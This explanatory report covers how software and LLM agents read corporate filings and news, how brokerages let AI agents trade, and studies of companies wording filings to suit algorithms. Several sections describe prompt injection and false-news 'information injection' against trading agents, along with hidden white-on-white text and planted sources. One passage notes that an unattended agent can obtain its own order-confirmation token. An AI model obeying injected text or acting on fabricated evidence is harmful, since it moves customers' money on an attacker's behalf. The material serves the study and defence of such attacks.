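# Writing for machine readers and the manipulation of text that AI systems act on

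## How machines read documents and act on them

A machine reader is software that turns a text into a score, a summary or a decision. Investors use machine readers on company reports and news, employers on job applications, courts on legal filings, and shoppers on product pages. Early machine readers in finance counted words. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read a passage and write a response to it. Some of these newer readers can also buy and sell shares.

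People who expect software to act on their writing have reason to adapt it. A company can choose words that will score well when software rates its annual report, and a fraudster can publish a false headline to trigger automated trades. Finance is a good place to study both because US public companies must publish reports on a fixed schedule and share prices show the reaction quickly.

### From announcement to order

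Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer files its 10-K, the annual report that US public companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In one section, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), executives explain the year's results. The filing appears on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, where programs constantly check for new documents and download them. These automated downloads have multiplied since the early 2000s.

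The file arrives as HTML. A program strips out the formatting and keeps the characters, so the machine gets something different from what a person sees. A table can collapse into a run of numbers with no column headings. A chart stored as a picture drops out unless the software also processes images. White text on a white page, which a person can't see, comes through because the program removes its colour with the rest of the formatting.

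Next the software has to match the text to a company. This is easy for an SEC filing, which includes a numeric identifier for the filer. A news story or social media post may include only a name, so the software must work out whether "Delta" means the airline or the faucet maker.

Then comes the reading proper. The software may produce a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative the text reads to a given algorithm, or it may write a summary for an analyst. In a fully automated system the result feeds an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a study of attacks on trading software, write the reading and the order as a single function:

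π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is the day's market data (prices, volume and technical indicators) and x is the text, which comes from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analyst commentary. The output has four parts: an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, a price tp at which to take profits, and a price sl at which to sell to limit a loss. The agent they built for their tests is 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They argue that more elaborate designs take minutes to make each decision, and that by then the news has lost its trading value. In the systems they describe, nobody checks x for accuracy before it reaches the model.

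### Three generations of reader

An invented sentence from the manufacturer's MD&A shows how the readers differ: "The net loss narrowed to $2 million from $9 million, although our largest customer did not renew its contract." It contains both good and bad news, and the bad news may well matter more.

The oldest kind of machine reader looks up each word in a list. In finance the usual list is the Loughran-McDonald (LM) dictionary, published in 2011, which sorts words by the tone they carry in company reports. General-purpose lists had counted words such as "liability" as negative, though they are routine in accounts. In the sample sentence, a counter that uses the LM dictionary flags only "loss". If it skips the figures, the score is one negative word in seventeen, or about 6 percent. The counter misses that the loss shrank and that a customer left, since "did not renew its contract" contains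 no negative word. But anyone can rerun the count and see exactly which word produced the score.

Trained classifiers came next. BERT, which Google released in 2018, represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it, so "loss" gets different numbers before "narrowed" than before "widened". Developers then show the model many sentences that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. Several teams have built financial versions called FinBERT. Such a classifier can learn that a narrowing loss is good news, but it typically returns one label and a probability, with no reasons, and one label is a poor fit for a sentence that contains both good and bad news. The original BERT also accepts only 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, about a page of text, so users have to feed it a 10-K in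 pieces.

An LLM can process far more text at once and answer questions about it. If asked what the sample sentence means for next year's revenue, it can connect the lost contract with a note forty pages later disclosing that the same customer bought a third of the company's output. It can also get this wrong, or state a figure that isn't in the filing.

The best-known test of LLMs on financial news used models that are now old. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 to label headlines about 4,123 US stocks as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. Portfolios built on the labels matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90 percent of days. Nobody could have traded on that first move, but prices tended to drift the same way over the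 next day or two.

Sharpe ratios, which measure return against risk, are useful for comparing generations of reader. Among strategies that traded on the drift, the ratio was 2.97 for GPT-4, 1.66 for GPT-3.5, and 1.26 for DistilBART-MNLI, a much smaller language model. Most of the basic models tested lost money. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on news that requires some inference, such as share dealings by a company's own executives, and small on formulaic announcements. The ranking is probably more informative than the ratios themselves, because returns to the GPT-4 strategy fell steeply over the period. Lopez-Lira and Tang tentatively link this decline to the spread of LLMs among investors.

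### Who uses them now

Much of this machine reading still produces answers for a person. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), investors ask questions about filings using ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and specialist tools such as the market research platform AlphaSense. An AlphaSense user can ask whether Tesla has materially changed its accounting policies in recent years and get an answer with citations to the filings. The investor can then check the cited passages before acting.

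A text-reading agent removes that check. It is an LLM system that reads outside text and takes an action, such as placing a trade, without a person approving each step. In 2026 several brokers began letting ordinary customers run one. Most of them rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets an AI application call another company's tools, for instance to fetch a balance or submit an order. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) reviewed 14 brokers and found that seven had their own MCP servers, all launched that year.

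Brokerages' AI agent products differ most in who makes the final decision on an order. Dharap (2026) reported in *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management* that Public, a brokerage app, began to roll out its agents on 31 March. Two larger firms followed. Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May, and in September it announced agents inside its own app. Interactive Brokers introduced a link to Claude on 1 June, under which the client approves every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). In October it added a mode that doesn't require approval.

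| Product | Start in 2026 | Who approves an order | What the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | 31 March | The customer approves a strategy once; trades then run without notice | No cap that the customer can set |
| Robinhood, customers' own agents | 27 May | Nobody, unless the customer turns approvals on | Money in a separate account |
| Interactive Brokers, standard link | 1 June | The client submits every order | Nothing by itself |
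| Robinhood Agents, built into the app | Announced 29 September | The customer, unless they turn approvals off | Money in a separate account |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | 21 October | Nobody, once the client qualifies | Cash in a separate partition |

According to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, clients must approve at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks before they can use the autonomous mode, which excludes margin trading, short selling and penny stocks. Some safeguards at other brokers are weaker than they look. At tastytrade, every order needs a confirmation token from a trial run of that same order, but Inskip found that an unattended agent can obtain the token by itself. The token therefore proves that nobody altered the order, but not that a person wanted it.

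It is hard to say how much trading these agents do. Robinhood reported in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described these tool uses as transactions, but a tool use can be just a price lookup. Roberts also wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have the built-in agents that week, but the company described them as "coming soon" in its announcement, and Inskip found the rollout still unfinished in early November. These counts also don't distinguish agents that trade on news they read from agents that carry out an instruction, such as to buy $200 of Ford.

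Published text can still affect orders. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* tells customers that the company's agents may use news, articles and research from outside websites, that the company does not verify this material, and that whether a trade happens may depend on it. Robinhood offers its agents a paid add-on that tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" across thousands of stocks. All three brokers make the customer responsible for the resulting orders.

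### Instructions and evidence in one stream

An LLM receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. For a trading agent, that sequence might contain, in order, the developer's rules, the customer's request, the day's prices, the text of a filing and a dozen headlines. Developers mark where each part starts and train models to give the developer's rules more weight than a web page the agent has fetched, but the models can fail to do so. A well-built database program sends commands and data through separate channels, so the database never runs a customer's surname as a command. An LLM has no such separation and computes each new token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in the filing can shape the output by the same mechanism as a sentence from the developer.

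Prompt injection means placing text in a document so that a model treats it as an instruction instead of material to assess. An attacker might add a sentence to a press release instructing the software to rate the company highly. A human analyst would find the sentence absurd, but a model may comply, depending on its training and on how firmly the developer has defined its task.

Text can also steer an agent without instructing it to do anything. Wang and Saxena call this information injection, which means placing false or slanted evidence where an agent looks for facts. Their trading agent is in effect told to "treat news as evidence and act on it". If it reads a fabricated report that a chief executive has been arrested, it can follow all its rules and still do what the attacker hoped.

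Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which added text changes the system's decision. Wang and Saxena first record what the agent does with ordinary text, at a setting that makes its output repeatable. They then add the attack text and run the agent again, ten times in the main tests, with a little randomness switched on:

attack success rate = runs in which the decision changed ÷ all runs

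If an agent that would have held a stock now sells it in seven runs out of ten, the rate is 70 percent. Any change in the action or the number of shares counts, even in a direction the attacker did not choose, on the reasoning that an attacker who can foresee a change can profit from it either way. Other researchers may count only the outcome the attacker wanted, which gives lower figures for the same behaviour. Randomness can also change a decision occasionally, so it helps to know how often decisions change when the added text is harmless.

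### Four ways to exploit a machine reader

We can reuse the example of the manufacturer with the shrinking loss and the departing customer, this time with someone trying to get software to assess the company more favorably.

- Slanting true statements: the company replaces "the net loss narrowed" with "our net result improved". Both are accurate. For a program that uses the LM dictionary, a negative word has gone and a positive one has arrived.
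- Hiding text: the company adds characters that software extracts from the file but a person viewing it does not see. They might be words of praise, or an instruction, in which case the hidden text is also a prompt injection.
- Inventing evidence: somebody publishes a false report that the customer has renewed after all. Human traders fall for this as well, as they did in 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House.
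- Planting sources: somebody puts up web pages, reviews or forum posts where an AI assistant is likely to search, so that its answer about the manufacturer draws on them. The pages may be false, or merely one-sided.

The methods combine easily because slanting and inventing affect whether the words are true, hiding affects who can see them, and planting affects where they sit. Only someone who controls the filing can slant it or hide text in it, and a company has to answer for what it files. Outsiders can invent or plant text. Wang and Saxena deliberately assume a weak attacker, who has a public social media account and doesn't know the agent's model or instructions.

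Plenty of writing for machines falls under none of the four. A company makes conversion errors less likely, and helps human readers too, when it gives every table a clear header row, puts the unit beside each figure and writes "fiscal year 2026" instead of "the year". The SEC requires companies to tag the figures in their financial statements so that software can extract them. One way to tell such writing from manipulation is to check whether it brings the machine's output closer to what a careful person would learn from the whole document, as clean tables do, or further from it, as white text on a white page does.

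Reordering a document is a harder case. Bradford Levy, a University of Chicago professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, asks students to get a more favourable response from an LLM by rearranging the sections of a 10-K without rewriting them. This can work because some models are more likely to miss information in the middle of a long document. A patient human could still find every fact, but if the model's summary leaves out the loss of a customer, the new order has misled an investor who relied on that summary. But companies also rearrange reports for reasons unrelated to software, and readers can't tell the motive from the finished document.

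## Evidence that companies changed their filings for algorithms

The best-known evidence that companies write for software predates chatbots. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied US annual and quarterly reports, mostly from 2004 to 2016. They concluded that companies whose filings attracted more automated downloads made those filings easier for software to process. After 2011, these companies also used fewer of the words that the Loughran-McDonald (LM) dictionary counts as negative. The researchers had no drafts or interviews, so they had to infer motive from which companies changed, which words disappeared and when.

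*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020), the version that the team presented in September 2020, already contained the main estimates, which later drafts repeat unchanged. The team then added tests on investors with AI staff, on BERT, and on companies' need for money and exposure to lawsuits. The published abstract features these additions but omits the contrast with dictionaries meant for human readers and the tone of executives' voices, which were both in the abstract of Cao and colleagues' working paper. A draft from June 2022, with almost the same abstract as the published article, sets out all the regressions.

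### Counting machine readers

The SEC's access logs for EDGAR recorded every request for a filing, with the time, the document and the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Cao and colleagues classified a request as coming from a machine if its address downloaded filings from more than 50 companies that day, or if the logs attributed the request to a web crawler. For each 10-K and 10-Q (the quarterly report), they counted downloads in the first seven days after it appeared.

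By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165,318,719 in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39 to 78 percent. The share reached 92 percent in the first half of 2017, the last period covered by the public logs that the team used.

A company can't know who will download a report that it hasn't filed yet. The researchers therefore estimated expected machine readership from the recent past:

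expected machine downloads = ln(average machine downloads per filing over the previous four quarters)

The logarithm puts changes on a proportional scale, so a rise from 100 to 200 downloads counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The team built the same measure for all other downloads, which stand in for human readers. In 2016 Campbell Soup and Tyson Foods were among the companies with the most machine downloads. Apple and Facebook had some of the lowest shares of machine downloads, presumably because so many people look up their filings.

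The measure can err in both directions. A graduate student who collects filings in bulk counts as a machine reader, while a fund that buys the same text from a data vendor doesn't appear in the logs under its own name. When Cao and colleagues matched the busiest addresses to large investors, five of the top ten were quantitative hedge funds, led by Renaissance Technologies with 536,753 downloads and Two Sigma with 515,255. This gives the measure some support, but the top 20 investors together made only about 2.5 million machine downloads from 2004 to 2016, less than 2 percent of the total for 2016 alone. Other users made most of the downloads, and the logs don't show whether they traded on the text.

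Trading times give the measure some support. The team timed the first profitable trade in the 15 minutes after each filing, meaning a purchase below the price at the end of that window or a sale above it. It came 13 to 22 seconds sooner when expected machine downloads were one standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) higher. The difference was larger for filings that software could process easily. The evidence was weaker for the first trade of any kind, and was not significant at the usual 5 percent level once the team compared each company only with itself.

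The gap between buying and selling prices also widened more after heavily downloaded filings, by 0.14 percentage points, or about 19 percent of the median gap. Cao and colleagues attribute this to dealers protecting themselves from traders who have already processed the news.

### Files that software can process

To measure how easily a program could process a filing, the team borrowed five indicators from earlier accounting research:

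- Table extraction: how easily a program can separate tables from text.
- Number extraction: how easily it can pick figures out of the text.
- Table format: whether tables have headings and clear divisions between rows, columns and cells.
- Self-containedness: whether the filing holds all the needed information without relying on outside exhibits.
- Standard characters: the share of characters that belong to ASCII, the basic set that nearly all software can read.

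The researchers put the five measures on a common scale and averaged them into a readability score. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in the score, after accounting for permanent differences between companies and changes common to all companies in a year. Other downloads had no clear relation to the score.

The association varied across the components of the average. The same increase in machine downloads was associated with a rise of about 0.28 standard deviations in self-containedness and 0.22 in standard characters, but only about 0.05 in number extraction and in table format, which are arguably what a programmer would most want fixed. A company that adopts newer filing software could raise its score without anyone thinking about machine readers. Growth in downloads did predict a jump in readability the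 following year, which fits the idea that companies upgrade when they notice an automated audience. But average readability levelled off around 2011 while downloads kept multiplying.

### Two lists of negative words

Word choice is more contentious than clean tables, which mislead nobody. To study it, the team compared two dictionaries. The older one, the Harvard psychological dictionary, sorts general English words into categories, including a negative one. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied it to 50,115 annual reports and found that 73.8 percent of the words it flagged as negative were not normally negative in finance. Besides routine words such as "tax" and "cost", it flagged "mine" and "cancer", which may reflect a company's industry more than its prospects. The second dictionary, Loughran and McDonald's own (LM), has 2,337 negative words,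 including some that the Harvard list lacks, such as "misstatement" and "restated". Any company could use it to score a draft before filing.

If a company was writing for software that used the LM dictionary, negative words on the LM list should become rarer, but only after the list became available in 2011. Negative words on the Harvard list need not change. If the company instead had better news, or wanted to sound more cheerful to everybody, negative words from both lists should become rarer.

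The two scores can differ for the same passage. The invented manufacturer from the previous section might write: "Parts for the new line arrived two weeks late. The restructuring, which combined two plants into one, had a cost of $4 million before tax."

An editor using the LM dictionary could change this to: "Parts for the new line arrived two weeks after the agreed date. The project, which combined two plants into one, had a cost of $4 million before tax."

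The counting rules in Loughran and McDonald's *Internet Appendix* (2011) treat only strings of two or more letters as words, so they exclude numbers and the word "a".

| Version | Words counted | LM negative words | Harvard negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | "late", "restructuring" (8.7%) | "cost", "tax" (8.7%) |
| Reworded | 26 | None (0%) | "cost", "tax" (7.7%) |

The LM score falls to zero, although a person would learn the same facts about the late parts and the expensive project from either version, unless they relied on searching for "restructuring", which no longer appears. The Harvard score barely changes, and only because the new version is longer. Real filings score much lower than this short passage, averaging 1.6 LM words and 4.0 Harvard words per 100.

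The Harvard list is a poor proxy for human judgment, however. An experienced investor worries about "misstatement" but not "tax", so a company that avoids LM words may be trying to reassure people as well as score better with software. Comparing the two lists does help rule out a generally more positive tone and the growing length of annual reports as explanations, since either would lower both scores. To link the change to machines in particular, the paper had to rely on the timing of the change and on the download data.

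### Before and after the dictionary

Cao and colleagues used a difference-in-differences regression. It compares the change after 2011 at companies with many machine downloads with the change over the same years at companies with few:

S = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + δO + γX + α(company) + α(year) + ε

- S is the negative score of one filing: LM words per 100, Harvard words per 100, or the first minus the second.
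- M is expected machine downloads, and O is expected downloads by everyone else.
- Post is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for filings up to 2010. The team left out 2011, the year the dictionary appeared in print.
- β₂ is the relation between machine downloads and negative words before the dictionary, and β₁ is how much that relation changed afterwards. If companies were writing for software, β₁ should be negative for the LM score but not for the Harvard score.
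- X stands for eleven company characteristics, such as size, profitability, debt and the number of analysts who follow the stock.
- α(company) absorbs whatever is permanently different about a company, and α(year) absorbs whatever affects all companies in a given year. A second version replaces the company term with one for its industry.
- ε is whatever remains unexplained.

| Score | β₁ with company term | β₁ with industry term |
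|---|---|---|
| LM | −0.050 | −0.062 |
| Harvard | +0.029 | +0.010 |
| LM minus Harvard | −0.079 | −0.072 |

All of these estimates are statistically significant except the +0.010. Harvard words may have increased because managers replaced LM words with synonyms on the Harvard list. Over a third of the −0.079 comes from this increase, so that figure overstates how much companies cut LM words.

The team also plotted the gap between the LM and Harvard scores for the third of filings with the most expected machine downloads and the third with the fewest. The gap followed the same trend in both groups until 2011 and then diverged. Companies whose filings had high expected machine downloads also cut back on words from the dictionary's lists for litigation, uncertainty, and weak or strong confidence, such as "possibly" and "must".

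Of the words that only the LM dictionary flags, "restructuring", "termination", "restatement", "misstatement" and "late" were among those that declined most across all filings. The ten largest drops ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 uses per filing. But companies also need these words less often as a financial crisis recedes. To account for this, the researchers added controls for misstatements pursued by the SEC, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives, and the combined estimate barely changed, from −0.079 to −0.078. Those events are rare, however, and the controls would miss an ordinary restructuring or a run of poor quarters. A recovery that favoured heavily downloaded companies could still account for part of the result.

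The publication date is also an imperfect cutoff. An early version, Loughran and McDonald (2009), was online from January 2009, so some companies and investors could have used the list during the period the regression treats as before publication. The SEC also phased in its tagging rule for financial statements between 2009 and 2011, which may have made many companies think about automated readers around the same time.

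#### How large the change was

For each standard deviation increase in machine downloads, the LM score fell by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points after 2011. In a 10,000-word filing, that is 9 to 11 fewer negative words out of roughly 160.

Even this may make the effect seem larger than it is. One standard deviation is a nearly sixfold difference in downloads, and much of that spread comes from growth in downloading over the years. Year, company and ordinary characteristics explain about 94 percent of the variation in expected machine downloads, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation roughly a quarter as large. A typical difference in machine readership between two otherwise similar companies in the same year would therefore correspond to about two words in 10,000. No reader would notice an effect that small in a single report, but a regression can detect it across more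 than 158,000 filings.

Averages can hide a minority of companies that edit heavily, and a fund that ranks thousands of stocks by score may respond to small differences near its cutoff.

### Which companies responded most

If managers trim words on purpose, they should do it more when they have more to gain and less when it could get them into trouble. Cao and colleagues model this trade-off formally. They first looked at the quarter of companies with the greatest upcoming need for outside finance, measured by how much more debt and equity they issued than in the year before. The combined estimate was −0.102 for these companies and −0.075 for the rest. The difference is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.07 on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test. The statistical evidence for a corresponding difference in readability was much stronger.

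Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits changed their filings less, with an estimate of −0.054 against −0.090 elsewhere. This is one of the more persuasive results in the paper, because there is no obvious reason the change would vary with legal risk if it were only a side effect of economic recovery. The result would be stronger if the team had measured that risk for each company instead of each industry.

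#### Investors with AI staff

The team also used two measures of machine readership that didn't rely on the logs. The first was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs in the past five years. The second was the supply of people with IT degrees in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters, weighted by how much each investor owned. Most investors chose their headquarters before the AI era, so the second measure is less likely to reflect how a company writes. An increase of one standard deviation in the first measure was associated with a readability score 0.04 standard deviations higher, and the same increase in the second with a score 0.12 standard deviations higher.

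These measures were used to repeat the before-and-after test for the release of BERT in 2018. This time, the score was the share of MD&A sentences that a FinBERT model classed as negative. After BERT's release, that share fell more at companies with more AI-equipped investors (coefficient −4.28) and at companies whose investors were based where IT talent was plentiful (−0.98). Both results were statistically significant, the second more strongly.

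However, the BERT test is fairly weak as a repeat of the 2011 result. The data end in 2019 and the researchers left out 2018, so the "after" period is only one year, 2019. BERT also came with no list of words to avoid, so a company would have had to run its drafts through a trained classifier. The FinBERT version that the researchers used dates from 2020, after all the filings in the test. Companies could have used another model, or they could have kept removing negative language for reasons unrelated to BERT.

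#### Managers' voices

Some executives admit to adjusting how they speak. Cao and colleagues cite Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, who took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. To look for a wider pattern, they collected audio of 43,462 conference calls from 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016. They used open-source software to rate each voice for valence (how positive it sounded) and arousal (how excited it sounded).

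Managers sounded more positive at companies with more machine downloads, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of downloads. Downloads were much more weakly related to how excited managers sounded. The results barely changed when the team accounted for whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts. However, the test has no before-and-after comparison, and downloads of written filings only indirectly indicate who uses software to analyze recordings. Managers may simply sound more confident when a company is doing well in ways that earnings forecasts don't capture.

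### Funds that traded on the words

Direct replications of the filing results are hard to find, but a later study tests whether the machines reading the filings used the dictionary, which those results depend on. Zeng (2023), in *Textual Analysis of Annual Reports in Hedge Fund Industry*, matched addresses in the SEC logs to hedge funds and identified 654 that had downloaded filings by machine in at least one quarter. The number active in a year grew from 178 in 2003 to 607 in 2017. Zeng then compared changes in these funds' holdings with the tone of the reports they had downloaded.

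A fund increased its position in a stock by about 2 percent in the quarter when the LM-based tone of the report it downloaded was one standard deviation more positive. Zeng found no such relation when the same funds traded stocks whose reports they hadn't downloaded, or when banks and insurers downloaded reports in bulk. Most of the effect came from funds selling shares of companies whose reports had many negative words, which would give managers a reason to avoid such words.

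The timing also fits, because the funds' trades began to follow LM tone around the time the dictionary came out, while their response to Harvard negative words weakened. Zeng gets similar results with 2010 as the starting point, but not with 2012, perhaps because some funds had already picked up the list from the online version. The SEC's newer logs omit IP addresses, so for the years after BERT, Zeng had to assume that funds kept their earlier habits. On that assumption, the funds also began to trade on BERT-based tone after 2018.

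Trading on these scores soon became less profitable. Zeng built a portfolio that bought stocks with positive reports and sold stocks with negative ones. From 2003 to 2022, it earned about 5.2 percent a year beyond what standard risk factors explain. After the dictionary was published, this excess return shrank, and it disappeared when Zeng also accounted for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. Cao and colleagues also found that LM scores predicted returns less well after 2011. Companies removing negative words from their filings could explain this pattern, but so could investors trading on the published signal until the profit shrank.

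### Whether avoiding words misleads anyone

Neither study shows that an investor formed a false belief. Cao and colleagues counted words and didn't check whether the filings still reported the same facts, so their results can't distinguish a company that wrote "two weeks after the agreed date" from one that stopped mentioning the delay. Some substitutions also lose information. If a customer "terminated" a contract and the company writes that the contract "ended", readers no longer learn that somebody cut it short.

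When a reworded filing still states the facts, it mainly harms people who rely on the score without reading the text. They may rank a company too favourably, or pay for a signal that has stopped working. The dictionary also becomes outdated. In *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024) tracked the LM words using word embeddings, which represent a word by the words that tend to appear near it. They found that the negative words had become less negative over time in annual reports. Companies may have surrounded the flagged words with milder language, or kept them mostly in routine legal passages. Either way, someone who still counts every flagged word as bad news could now be too harsh on companies that never edited for the list.

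## How companies write now that investors use chatbots

A company that wanted to score well with a word counter could look up which words to avoid. No such list exists for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but companies have reason to care about its answers. *KI als neuer Stakeholder* ("AI as a new stakeholder", 2026), a webinar by the consulting firm Forvis Mazars, cites a University of Washington survey in which 47 percent of 2,175 retail investors used generative AI to learn about companies and investments.

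Writing with AI is different from writing for AI. Writing with AI means letting a model draft or polish a text, while writing for AI means choosing words, order or format to suit the software that will read it. A lawyer can delete "impairment" by hand to suit an algorithm, and an assistant can have ChatGPT draft a shareholder letter without thinking about machine readers. Detectors of AI-written text measure only writing with AI. There is much less evidence on writing for AI, and the boldest recent claims about it come from one researcher.

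### Bar-Hava's two studies

Keren Bar-Hava, a business professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, described the first study in a Wall Street Journal opinion article in June 2025. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability that summarised the article, she examined 108 MD&A sections that 27 large US companies published from 2021 to 2024. The tone grew steadily more positive, even when results got worse, and the most positive reports often came from the worst-performing companies. Words such as "growth" and "resilient" became more common, while "might" and "could" became rarer.

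Bar-Hava attributes this to "AI-induced disclosure pressure". She says companies worry that software will flag vague language and rank them below competitors who sound more confident, and that one badly worded sentence will spread through analysts' dashboards and news summaries. But the study related tone to financial results and did not measure whether companies were writing for machines.

Her second study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, tries to supply one. She had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini read 80 MD&A sections from 20 S&P 100 companies, again from 2021 to 2024. Both models followed the same instructions and gave each section two scores from 0 to 5.

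| Score | What it is meant to capture | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Orientation Score | Writing suited to software | Measurable language, use of keywords, structured formatting, impersonal tone, consistent tone |
| AI Manipulation Exposure Index (AI-MEX) | Tone that may be manipulative | Upbeat language despite poor financials, missing performance indicators, vague aspirations, heavy repetition of positive terms |

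AI Orientation Scores rose steadily over the four years. AI-MEX scores were significantly higher at companies with weak finances, such as a net loss or deteriorating cash flow. By 2024, more than 60 percent of the 20 companies scored high on both.

Twenty companies is a small sample, and their 80 reports are not independent observations, since companies reuse much of the previous year's text. The rubrics are a bigger problem. Clear structure and measurable statements also help human readers, so a high AI Orientation Score doesn't show whether a company was writing for machines or people. AI-MEX is partly circular because one of its criteria is upbeat language despite poor financials, which a company with good results can't meet. Weak companies would therefore tend to score higher even if every company wrote in the same tone.

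Using LLMs as judges adds uncertainty. ChatGPT and Gemini gave highly correlated scores, which suggests that the scoring is repeatable but doesn't show that it is accurate, because two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Bar-Hava doesn't describe the usual check, which is to have accountants score some of the reports without seeing the models' answers. She also treats agreement between the models as confirmation and disagreement as a warning sign about the company, so neither outcome could count against the method.

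Bar-Hava also doesn't describe a comparison with companies that have few machine readers. Cao and colleagues were able to compare companies whose reports were heavily downloaded by machines with other companies, before and after the LM dictionary came out. Bar-Hava reports a trend among some of the world's most closely followed companies, over years that also brought high inflation and a sharp rise in interest rates. It would be easy to run the same prompts on small companies' reports, or on reports from 2010. If the 2010 reports also scored 3 or 4, the AI Orientation Score would be measuring something other than adaptation to AI.

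At most, the two studies show that large companies' MD&As became more upbeat and more uniform, sometimes while results worsened. Another possible reason for the change is that companies had started drafting with chatbots, which tend to write cheerful, orderly prose for any reader.

### Writing with AI

AI drafting spread fastest in less formal documents. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated the share of text on three press release services that an LLM had written or modified. Before ChatGPT launched, the estimate was around 2 to 3 percent, which must be detection error. It rose sharply from early 2023, about two quarters after the launch.

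Filings seem to contain much less AI-written text. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites an estimate that AI wrote up to 4.5 percent of new text in several types of company disclosure in 2024. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal analyses that found signs of AI text in the prepared remarks on earnings calls, but little in SEC filings. If these figures are roughly right, AI drafting can explain only a small part of the change that Bar-Hava reports in MD&As.

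Earnings calls are useful for studying AI drafting because executives read out a script and then answer questions live. In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) ran two commercial AI-text detectors on both parts. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text increased in the scripts but not in the answers. A general change in how executives talk would probably have affected both, so this is fairly good evidence that companies were using AI to write the scripts. The AI-like passages were more positive, less uncertain and more forward-looking than other text, and they were more common at smaller and younger companies.

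*More Than Human* covers a longer period and examines whether AI helps managers mislead. The researchers used LLMs to measure AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. They found it in many companies and industries, and its use grew over time. Like Irons, they found that it was more positive than other language. But managers with stronger incentives to distort the market's view of their company used it less, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if AI drafting were mainly a tool for deception. One possible explanation is that managers who want to mislead prefer to choose their own words.

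The study also links AI-generated language to larger share price reactions to earnings releases, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. These benefits were greater where the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. Well-run companies might adopt AI sooner, which could explain these links, so the researchers also used instrumental variables. This method relies on finding a factor that affects investors only by changing how much a company uses AI, and its results are reliable only if that assumption holds. The results suggested that AI-generated language caused the improvement. The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it is unclear whether the benefit is large enough to matter to an investor.

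Irons found a less favourable result, with share prices following the tone of AI-like text less closely than that of ordinary text. Both results could be true, since investors might react more strongly to the earnings news in a clear script but pay less attention to its cheerful tone.

*More Than Human* is about who or what produced the words, not the intended reader, so it doesn't refute Bar-Hava. But it does undercut the assumption that text with a chatbot's polish is a sign of manipulation. AI drafting can also do harm without being deceptive. Esade's *When AI writes risk* argues that a drafting tool can make risk disclosures more fluent but less sensitive to changes at the company.

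Style is also weak evidence that AI wrote a particular document. Many people associate the sentence pattern "not just this, it's that" with chatbots. Fortune (2026) reported that Barron's found it in 49 documents from large US companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Citizens Financial and Synopsys, which had both used the pattern, said their communications teams use AI assistance, but the brokerage Schwab said its own example was entirely human-written.

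### What managers do when they expect AI readers

The strongest evidence on managers' reactions comes from a randomised experiment in China, where many listed companies hold online earnings conferences at which investors type questions and managers reply in writing. *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors* (Lin, 2025) covered 2,734 conferences between 14 April and 6 June 2025. Every company received four questions about the current and future performance of the company and its industry. For each conference, a computer chose between two versions of the questions with equal probability. One version used ordinary language. The other used robotic phrasing, a tag such as "[inquiry-001]" and, where the platform allowed it, a chatbot-style profile picture.

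*Talk to AI-Equipped Investors* (Ni, 2025) reports that managers were 13 percent less likely to answer AI-styled questions. When they did answer, their tone was significantly less positive, especially about the current state of their industry. Ni attributes part of the drop in disclosure to managers behaving less strategically. Investors tended to hold off trading while these questions were pending, then reacted more strongly to the answers.

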